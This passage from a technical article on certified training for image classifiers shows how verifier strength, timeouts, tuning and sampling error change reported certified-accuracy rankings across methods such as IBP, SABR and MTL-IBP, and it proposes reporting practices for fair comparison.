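| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97% | 58.19% | 59.58% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 62.57% | 65.76% |
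| 8/255 | COLT | 27.5% | 27.60% | 31.81% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 33.38% | 33.18% | 33.33% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 34.97% | 35.30% | 35.43% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 35.13% | 35.25% | 35.70% |

COLT's certified accuracy hardly changed, because its original verifier was already strong. CROWN-IBP's rose by 4.22 points at $2/255$, which halved SABR's lead. At $8/255$, IBP matched SABR in certified accuracy, and SABR's remaining advantage was higher natural accuracy (52.00% versus 48.94%).

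Two figures went down, which shows that the networks changed as well as the verifier. SABR's main result already came from MN-BaB, so the same network should have scored the same. Its natural accuracy differs slightly between the two tables, which suggests a different training run. For CROWN-IBP at $8/255$, the quoted 33.38% belongs to a later version of the method, while the downloaded network came from Zhang and colleagues, who reported 33.06%.

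The better of two saved versions of the downloaded CROWN-IBP network for $2/255$ had 71.27% natural accuracy, close to the 71.52% in its paper. The verifier therefore probably accounts for most of the 4.22-point difference in certified accuracy.

SABR's lead over this CROWN-IBP network is real, since no sound verifier can certify more than 59.58% for the CROWN-IBP network. The comparison with COLT at $2/255$ is less certain. COLT's true robust accuracy lies between 61.02% and 66.17%, and SABR's between 62.57% and 65.76%, so COLT could be more robust even though both certified accuracies now come from the same verifier.

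### Retraining every method

Mao and colleagues went further in 2025. They retrained six certified training methods in one software library with one architecture, tuned each method, and certified all the networks with MN-BaB and the same 1,000-second limit. This table gives the published certified accuracy followed by the new one:

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
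|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 52.85% → 55.99% | 34.97% → 35.28% | 17.87% → 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 53.97% → 57.11% | 33.38% → 32.59% | 17.93% → 22.14% |
| SABR | 62.84% → 63.61% | 35.13% → 35.34% | 20.46% → 20.96% |
| TAPS | 61.56% → 61.27% | 35.10% → 35.25% | 20.82% → 21.58% |
| STAPS | 62.98% → 64.21% | 34.65% → 35.11% | 22.16% → 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 63.24% → 64.41% | 35.44% → 35.41% | 26.09% → 27.73% |

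At $2/255$, IBP and CROWN-IBP each gained 3.14 points, more than any of the newer methods. Weak verifiers or poor tuning in earlier work could explain these gains.

For IBP, the two causes can be roughly separated, because the new network's certified accuracy under interval bounds, the verifier behind the published figure, was 54.22%. The gain then splits as follows:

$$\underbrace{55.99 - 52.85}_{\text{total: } 3.14} \;=\; \underbrace{(54.22 - 52.85)}_{\text{training: } 1.37} \;+\; \underbrace{(55.99 - 54.22)}_{\text{verifier: } 1.77}.$$

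The same calculation for CROWN-IBP, with CROWN-IBP bounds as the old verifier, gives a gain of 0.89 points from training and 2.25 from the verifier. In both cases, the verifier accounts for more than half of the total gain.

The split is approximate, mainly because it measures the verifier's share on the new network. MN-BaB might have raised the old network's certified accuracy by a different amount, and for IBP nobody can check, because the old network was never published. Kaulen and colleagues retrained IBP with the published settings. Their network scored 53.21% under CROWN and 57.50% under attack, so its certified accuracy under branch and bound must lie between those two figures. That range is too wide to confirm or correct the 1.77 points.

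Chance also plays a part, since the average over three training runs was 0.67 points below the printed result.

The training share has several causes. One is a penalty on large weights. The new IBP network scored 55.99% with the penalty, 55.45% without it, and 54.11% with a penalty five times as strong. Another is a correction to batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's input using averages over the current batch of images. Some older programs changed these averages more than once within a training step. Correcting this made it possible to mix the ordinary loss into the training loss, which added a setting to tune. Mao and colleagues therefore argue that nobody can cleanly separate the effect of the correction from that of the tuning.

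In one example, IBP on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, tuning clearly accounts for most of the improvement. The published certified accuracy was 93.10%. The same settings in the new software gave 93.18%, and tuning raised that to 93.80%. The best published result for any of the newer methods was 0.52 points above IBP's. After retraining, the best newer method, TAPS, led IBP by only 0.15 points. Averaged over three runs, its lead was 0.08 points, less than the spread between runs.

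### One lead, measured four times

SABR's lead over CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ is a useful test case because there are four sets of figures for it, the last from Kaulen and colleagues.

| Comparison | SABR, certified | CROWN-IBP, certified | Lead in certified accuracy | Lead in natural accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, mixed verifiers | 62.84% | 53.97% | 8.87 | 7.72 |
| Re-certified with MN-BaB, 2022 | 62.57% | 58.19% | 4.38 | 8.25 |
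| Retrained, MN-BaB, 2025 | 63.61% | 57.11% | 6.50 | 10.26 |
| Retuned, α,β-CROWN, 2026 | 64.44% | 60.94% | 3.50 | 3.82 |

The lead shrinks by 4.49 points between the first two rows, with 4.22 coming from the higher CROWN-IBP figure and 0.27 from the lower SABR figure. The verifier therefore accounts for up to about half of the published lead. Its effect is smaller on the networks of Mao and colleagues. If they had used the published mix of verifiers, with MN-BaB for SABR and CROWN-IBP bounds for CROWN-IBP, the lead would have been 8.75 points instead of 6.50.

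The lead grew again in 2025, even though the verifier was the same as in 2022, because the retrained CROWN-IBP network was worse than the downloaded one. Under MN-BaB, the downloaded network had higher certified accuracy (58.19% against 57.11%) and higher natural accuracy (71.27% against 67.60%).

A likely cause is loss fusion, a shortcut that makes CROWN-IBP training practical on datasets with many classes. Mao and colleagues used it throughout. Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because the results were generally better without it. In their search, they also brought back the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one, which later work had dropped. Their CROWN-IBP network reached 76.33% natural accuracy, almost nine points more than the 2025 version.

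The 3.50-point lead in the last row depends on which networks are compared. Kaulen and colleagues list two networks per method for comparison with earlier papers, and the row uses each method's network with the higher certified accuracy. The other pair gives a lead of 4.25 points. With either pair, SABR remains ahead on both measures, but its lead in certified accuracy is less than half the published one.

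### Which advantages survive

At $8/255$ on CIFAR-10, the newer methods' lead in certified accuracy has almost disappeared. MTL-IBP led IBP by 0.47 points in the published figures and by 0.13 points after retraining in 2025. In the 2026 comparison, the listed IBP network with the highest certified accuracy was 0.08 points ahead of its MTL-IBP counterpart. MTL-IBP still had higher natural accuracy, at 54.18% against 50.98%. But Kaulen and colleagues also found an IBP network with 52.59% natural and 35.09% certified accuracy, which narrows that gap to 1.59 points at almost the same certified accuracy.

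The verifier can explain only a small part of this, since it added 0.33 points to the published IBP network's certified accuracy. The methods differed little at this radius to begin with, and tuning removed most of the remaining difference.

The newer methods' advantage over IBP is much more secure at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, MTL-IBP led IBP by 10.39 points in the published figures, 8.42 in 2025 and 8.55 in 2026. The Tiny ImageNet results are more mixed. The table adds results from De Palma, who retrained SABR and MTL-IBP in 2026 and averaged each over four runs.

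| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 17.87% | 17.93% | 20.46% | 26.09% |
| Mao and colleagues | 19.82% | 22.14% | 20.96% | 27.73% |
| De Palma | – | – | 26.46% | 26.37% |
| Kaulen and colleagues | 21.60% | 22.20% | 28.86% | 30.67% |

MTL-IBP stays far ahead of IBP and CROWN-IBP in every comparison that includes them. A better verifier could not change this for the 2025 networks, because certified accuracy cannot exceed adversarial accuracy, and CROWN-IBP's adversarial accuracy was only 22.31%.

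MTL-IBP's lead over SABR did not hold up. It was 5.63 points as published and 6.77 in 2025, but De Palma found a tie and Kaulen and colleagues a lead of 1.81 points. All of these SABR and MTL-IBP figures come from branch-and-bound verifiers, so the verifier is an unlikely explanation. The 2025 SABR network had an adversarial accuracy of 21.16%, which means that no verifier could have brought it anywhere near 26%. SABR simply had not been trained as well as it could be. (The published SABR figure also comes from images cropped to 56 by 56 pixels, whereas the later comparisons used 64 by 64.)

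The 2025 benchmark put SABR 1.18 points behind CROWN-IBP on this dataset, but in 2026 SABR was 6.66 points ahead. Mao and colleagues had mostly kept SABR's published box size and, when they changed it, tried only larger boxes. Kaulen and colleagues searched over the box size, the training radius and the training schedule together. Using one verifier for every network removed one source of unfairness from the 2025 comparison but did not correct for SABR's poor tuning.

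### Practice in 2026

Papers from 2026 still differ in their verifiers and time limits. For their main results, Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and De Palma used OVAL with a limit of 600 seconds.

Kaulen and colleagues still print the original papers' results beside their own, along with those of the 2025 benchmark, and the size of the improvement depends on which results are used for comparison. One of their IBP networks for $2/255$ has a certified accuracy 2.69 points higher than the original IBP figure, which came from interval bounds. Another has the same certified accuracy as the 2025 network, 55.99%, and is better only in natural accuracy.

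They also compare certified accuracies from verifiers of different strength when checking their software. SABR's published figure is 62.84% under MN-BaB, while a retrained network reaches 46.29% under CROWN. A footnote explains the difference, but a reader who missed it might conclude that the retraining had failed.

De Palma quotes published results in an appendix but reran each baseline with the same software and verifier for the main experiments. Adding the attack-trained teacher to CC-IBP raised certified accuracy at $2/255$ from 63.51% to 64.43%. These are averages over six runs, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. This 0.92-point gain would be hard to interpret if the baseline came from another paper, because changing the verifier alone added 1.77 points to IBP and 2.25 to CROWN-IBP.

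The reruns also included IBP-R, which Müller and colleagues could not re-certify in 2022 because they had no IBP-R network. At $2/255$, IBP-R averaged 60.84% certified accuracy, below its published 61.97%, while SABR averaged 63.54%. SABR's lead over IBP-R therefore grew from 0.87 points to 2.70. Both published figures had come from strong verifiers, so neither method had been at a disadvantage that a common verifier would remove.

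## How should the verifier and the budget be fixed for a fair comparison?

A comparison of training methods is fair only if every network gets the same verifier and the same amount of computation. Researchers disagree about which verifier to use and how much computation to allow. The choice depends largely on whether they want to measure a network's robustness once or certify new inputs while the network is in use.

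### One strong verifier and a long timeout

Mao and colleagues run the same sequence on every network from certified training: interval bounds, CROWN-IBP bounds, then MN-BaB with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. They use the same type of graphics card for all networks with the same dataset and radius, so the time limit allows a similar amount of search for each.

The best argument for this rule is that true robust accuracy does not depend on the verifier. Robust inputs that a verifier fails to certify are measurement errors, and on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, a verifier that uses little compute makes these errors mostly on the newer methods. Certified and adversarial accuracy differ by at most 3.28 points on any of the six networks with the full sequence, but by up to 67.07 points with interval bounds alone.

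The rule counts a proof that takes 900 seconds the same as one that takes a few milliseconds, so critics can object that it favours training methods whose networks need a lot of search. This does not bias certified accuracy as a measure of robustness, because the image is robust however long the proof takes. It can, however, mislead readers who take certified accuracy as the share of inputs that a verifier could certify in everyday use.

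Computing time is the more serious problem. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks of Kaulen and colleagues for this setting took an average of 47 seconds per image, or about 131 hours per network on an H100. Kaulen and colleagues warn that evaluations on this scale may restrict the field to groups with large computing clusters. Other groups will keep copying older figures from other papers, which is how results from different verifiers came to be mixed in one table.

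### The best proof available for each network

Another option is to accept any sound proof, whichever verifier produced it and however long it took. No rule is better for reporting the certified accuracy of a single network. A proof stays valid even if another verifier times out on the same image, so adding a verifier can raise this accuracy but not lower it, and nobody has to rerun the earlier verifiers.

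Comparing certified accuracies from different verifiers can rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose one paper reports 55.99% for the IBP network of Mao and colleagues, certified with MN-BaB, and another reports 50.14% for their TAPS network, certified with CROWN-IBP bounds. The TAPS network is more robust, because MN-BaB certifies it on 61.27% of the images, while attacks show that the IBP network is robust on at most 56.10%. Yet the reported figures would put the IBP network almost six points ahead.

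Both figures in this example are correct lower limits, but much of the difference between them comes from a difference in verification effort, so it is a mistake to read it all as a difference in robustness.

### Cheap verification as the goal

Kaulen and colleagues want certified training to move toward verification that takes little compute. They object to papers that certify more images by using ever longer timeouts, since they found that much shorter ones were enough to tell methods apart.

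The case is strongest for networks in use. Certified accuracy on a test set does not tell a user whether the next image is robust, so each new image needs its own proof. At 47 seconds per image, one H100 could check about 77 images an hour, whereas interval bounds take only about as much work as two ordinary predictions. (The user doesn't know the correct class of a new image, so such a proof shows only that the prediction is stable, not that it is right.)

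Mao and colleagues' IBP network has far higher certified accuracy than their MTL-IBP network when both are verified with interval bounds. This ranking misrepresents which network is more robust, but it is the right one for a user who only has enough compute for interval bounds, because the IBP network would give that user far more certificates.

If researchers judged every method by interval bounds, they would reject networks that are better on both natural accuracy and true robustness.

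"Cheap" also needs a definition. Interval bounds, CROWN-IBP bounds and full CROWN are all fast compared with branch and bound, yet they give very different figures for MTL-IBP networks at $2/255$. Unless the field agrees on a limit such as one second per image on a named graphics card, authors can pick whichever fast verifier suits their network. Kaulen and colleagues do not propose such a limit, and they used 1,000 seconds per image for their own main results. Their appeal is therefore more useful as advice on what kind of network to aim for than as a rule for measuring one.

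### A curve over time

Papers could report certified accuracy at several time limits instead of one. This needs no extra runs if the verifier records how long it took on each image. For example, a single run with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image also shows how many proofs finished within 1, 10 or 100 seconds.

A sequence of verifiers gives similar information if the paper reports the certified accuracy after each one. Mao and colleagues do this for all six methods, although only for CIFAR-10 at $2/255$. Readers who need fast certificates and those who want to know the true robustness can use the same table.

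However, curves can cross. The IBP network is far ahead under interval bounds but far behind after the full sequence, so neither network is better at every budget. Authors who choose their headline budget after seeing the curves can pick the one that makes their method look best. The reconstruction from a single run also fails if the verifier searches differently under a shorter limit or abandons runs that look unlikely to finish.

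The best way to compare the robustness that training methods produce is to run Mao and colleagues' sequence on every network, publish the curve from the same runs, and use the long-timeout figure as the headline. For a network that has to certify new inputs, the headline should be the figure at the budget its users will have, even if a longer run would prove more.

### Choosing networks before the final verification

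A group that has enough compute to run strong verification on its final networks usually doesn't have enough to run it while tuning. Kaulen and colleagues trained 300 networks for each method and setting. If each of the 300 MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ had taken as long to verify as the final networks did, verifying them all would have taken four and a half years on one H100.

Their protocol uses cheap verifiers until the last step:

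1. Train 10 networks with random settings. Measure natural accuracy and certified accuracy, using interval bounds, CROWN-IBP bounds and full CROWN.
2. Fit a statistical model to each of the two accuracies, so that it predicts them for settings nobody has tried.
3. Train a network with the settings that should improve the Pareto front most. Networks below a minimum natural or certified accuracy do not count.
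4. Update the models and repeat until the search has trained 100 networks. Run three such searches and merge their fronts.
5. If more than five networks remain, group those with nearly the same accuracies and pick one from each group at random.
6. Run α,β-CROWN on the finalists.

This search can discard the best network in several ways. One is by requiring a minimum certified accuracy, set at 40% at $2/255$, from the fast verifier's result. STAPS and MTL-IBP, the two best networks under MN-BaB in Mao and colleagues' results, both fall below 40% with CROWN-IBP bounds and would pass only if full CROWN raised them above it.

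A network can also meet the minimum and still be excluded from the front. In the same benchmark, the SABR network has higher natural accuracy than the STAPS network (77.86% against 77.05%) and higher certified accuracy under CROWN-IBP bounds (44.79% against 30.92%). A search with those bounds would discard the STAPS network, even though MN-BaB certifies higher accuracy for it than for the SABR network (64.21% against 63.61%). Kaulen and colleagues search within one method at a time, but the same reversal could occur between two networks trained with the same method.

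The statistical models add to the risk because they learn only from figures produced by verifiers that use little compute. They therefore direct later trials towards settings on which those verifiers succeed.

How much this matters in practice is unclear. For the MTL-IBP finalists at $2/255$, the ranking from the quick evaluation agreed only weakly with the ranking from complete verification, which is a reason for concern. But the search did not simply favour networks that are easy to verify. The MTL-IBP networks it selected for this setting gave the interval-bound loss a weight of only 0.001 to 0.002, compared with 0.01 in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. On Tiny ImageNet, the selected weights were about 0.001, the smallest value the search allowed, so a smaller weight might have worked better.

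#### A filter that cannot discard the best network

Attacks are a safer way to choose which networks to verify, because certified accuracy can never exceed adversarial accuracy. Suppose a verifier has certified 64.41% of the images for one network. Any other network with an adversarial accuracy below 64.41% must have a lower certified accuracy, whichever verifier is used. If its natural accuracy is also no higher than the first network's, researchers can drop it without verifying it.

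For the six networks of Mao and colleagues, the filter cuts the number of long verification runs from six to three. The MTL-IBP network is verified first because it has the highest adversarial accuracy. Its certified accuracy of 64.41% exceeds the adversarial accuracy of IBP (56.10%), CROWN-IBP (57.28%) and TAPS (62.62%). These three also have lower natural accuracy than MTL-IBP, so the filter rules them out. Only SABR and STAPS still need the full sequence.

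The filter would never remove networks trained only on attacks, because their adversarial accuracy is high. A complete verifier could run for months on one of these networks and prove almost nothing. A short trial on a few hundred images would identify such networks early.

Researchers who keep the fast search could audit it by running the complete verifier on 500 images for each of ten randomly chosen rejected networks. At 47 seconds per image, this would take about 65 hours, compared with 1,311 hours for the MTL-IBP finalists at $2/255$. Rejected networks may take longer per image, but a shorter timeout would still reveal a network that gains 20 or 30 points from branch and bound.

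#### Where to save computing time

When computing time is short, Kaulen and colleagues recommend shortening the verification timeout before reducing the number of networks searched. They measured the search's progress by the area of the accuracy plot that the front covers. Doubling the search from 50 to 100 networks per run increased this area by 4% for CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$ and by 9% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet. A group that halved the search to allow longer timeouts could get precise figures for poorly tuned networks.

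Every method also needs to be tuned for the same target. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy and treated gains in natural accuracy as a bonus. Kaulen and colleagues argue that a single network per method can mislead, so researchers should compare whole Pareto fronts. At the smaller radii, for example, they found that SABR gave the best results when natural accuracy mattered more, and MTL-IBP when certified accuracy did.

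#### Which images to tune on

Most of the field, including Mao and colleagues, has tuned settings on the same images it uses for the reported figures. This favours settings that happen to suit those images, and a larger search has more chances to find them. Kaulen and colleagues followed the practice to keep their results comparable, but they call it "clearly problematic" and tested its effect. They repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with 20% of the training images held out for tuning, then verified the chosen networks on the test set. The new fronts were worse than the old ones for all four methods at $2/255$ and in almost every case at $8/255$.

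They conclude that earlier papers substantially overestimated how well certified training works on new images. Some of the drop may instead be because holding out a fifth of the images leaves fewer to train on.

RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* is an open-source library that puts nine certified training methods, an attack, the fast verifiers and α,β-CROWN behind one interface. Its documentation makes the better practice easy to follow by including an example search that tunes on held-out images and uses the test set only at the end. But the example also sets the minimum certified accuracy to 40%, so anyone who copies it risks rejecting a network that only branch and bound can verify.

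### When is a ranking established?

Suppose network A has adversarial accuracy $a_A$ and network B has certified accuracy $c_B$, both on the same test images. If

$$c_B > a_A,$$

then B is robust on more of these images than A. If neither network passes this test against the other, the order is open, as it was for these three networks on CIFAR-10 at $2/255$:

| Network | Certified | Adversarial | Undecided images |
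|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 63.61% | 65.56% | 195 |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 66.09% | 188 |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 67.69% | 328 |

Establishing MTL-IBP's lead over SABR would take at least 116 more results in MTL-IBP's favour. These could be new proofs for MTL-IBP, new counterexamples for SABR or a mixture, so a stronger attack can help as much as a stronger verifier. Establishing the opposite order would take at least 409 more results in SABR's favour.

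The test also works when researchers used different verifiers on the two networks. It needs only a lower bound for one network and an upper bound for the other, and each bound is valid regardless of the method used to obtain it. Adversarial accuracy is an upper bound, so a network can lose the comparison without anyone running a verifier on it. An old result from a weak verifier can therefore make the test inconclusive, but it cannot make the test give a wrong answer.

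Six networks form 15 pairs. Applying the test to all five settings in Mao and colleagues' benchmark gives very different results:

| Setting | Pairs with an established order |
|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 13 of 15 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 12 of 15 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5 of 15 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 14 of 15 |

On MNIST at 0.3, the certified figures differ by at most 0.31 points, and each range overlaps all the others. On CIFAR-10 at $8/255$, the only established result is that the CROWN-IBP network comes last.

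The test can rank trained networks but not the methods used to train them, because another network from the same method may be much better. On Tiny ImageNet, it ranked the six trained networks correctly and settled almost the whole order, with SABR second to last. Kaulen and colleagues later tuned other SABR networks, and one reached 28.86%, well above the 22.14% of the benchmark's CROWN-IBP network.

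### Sampling error and luck in training

The overlap test concerns a fixed set of images. A claim about new images of the same kind also has to allow for sampling error. If a verifier certifies a share $p$ of $n$ randomly drawn images, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a certified accuracy of 64%, the standard error is 2.1 percentage points for 500 images, 1.5 for 1,000 and 0.5 for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so 64% measured on 1,000 images has an interval of about 61% to 67%.

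Comparisons are more precise than this suggests if both networks face the same images, because some images are hard for every network. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Mao and colleagues certified 4,311 for all six networks at $2/255$ and 2,350 for none. Their counts imply that an average pair of networks differs on about 15% of the images. If $d$ is that share and $\Delta$ is the difference between the two certified accuracies, the standard error of the difference is

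$$\sqrt{\frac{d - \Delta^2}{n}}.$$

For a small difference between two such networks, this gives a standard error of about 0.4 points on 10,000 images and 1.2 on 1,000. If each network were tested on its own random sample, the standard errors would be 0.7 and 2.1 points. MTL-IBP's certified lead of 0.80 points over SABR is about two standard errors on the full test set, but on 1,000 images it would be less than one standard error, too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

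More images do not reduce the variation between training runs. Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference from earlier results as significant only if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw when they trained each method with three random seeds. That threshold is lenient, because if single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Mao and colleagues also measured larger standard deviations in some settings, such as 0.62 points for SABR at $8/255$.

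A large search keeps the best of many single runs, so luck has more influence on the result. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their selected CIFAR-10 configurations with three seeds, some that had been on the front were worse than others on both accuracies. Showing that one method beats another by half a point therefore takes several training runs of each, all evaluated with the same verifier and budget.

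### What a paper should report

Other researchers can check a certified figure, or add to it later, if the paper gives these details:

- The version of the verifier and any settings that differ from the defaults. Kaulen and colleagues state that they ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration and that they used version 0.4.2 of CTRAIN. The library had reached version 1.0.0 by 29 October 2026, and α,β-CROWN installs separately from it, so a paper should give a version for each.
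- The order of the verifiers and the number of images that each one certified.
- The timeout and its unit. With ten classes there are nine margins to prove, so 1,000 seconds per margin could mean 9,000 seconds per image. The paper should also say whether the limit is in elapsed time or processor time, and whether a rule can stop a run early.
- The hardware and the batch size. For CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues gave each run one H100, 14 processor cores and 220 GB of memory.
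- The number of test images and how the authors chose them. The first 500 images of a dataset can be unusually hard or easy.
- The attack behind the adversarial figure, since a weak attack leaves the upper limit too high. For networks from certified training, Mao and colleagues combined a gradient attack with MN-BaB's own search for counterexamples. For networks trained only on attacks, they used a standard collection of strong attacks called AutoAttack.
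- The number of undecided images, separately from those with a known counterexample.
- A file with the verdict and running time for each image. From this, readers can draw the curve over time, calculate the paired sampling error and combine proofs from several verifiers.
- The trained networks themselves.

The last item saves others the most work, since Müller and colleagues could not re-certify every method in 2022 because some networks were missing. Mao and colleagues released their networks and the full benchmark code, so anyone with a better verifier can update the benchmark's figures without retraining.

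Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms*, published 145 networks from their final Pareto fronts. A machine-readable list gives each network's accuracies and a SHA-256 digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If a downloaded file produces the same code, it is the network they measured. Each combination of dataset and architecture has a single verification budget, which avoids comparing figures from different timeouts.

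The collection contains only networks that were kept by the search and stayed on the front after complete verification. Other researchers can re-check these networks with a new verifier. To find out how many good networks the low-compute verifiers rejected, they would also need a random sample of the discarded networks.
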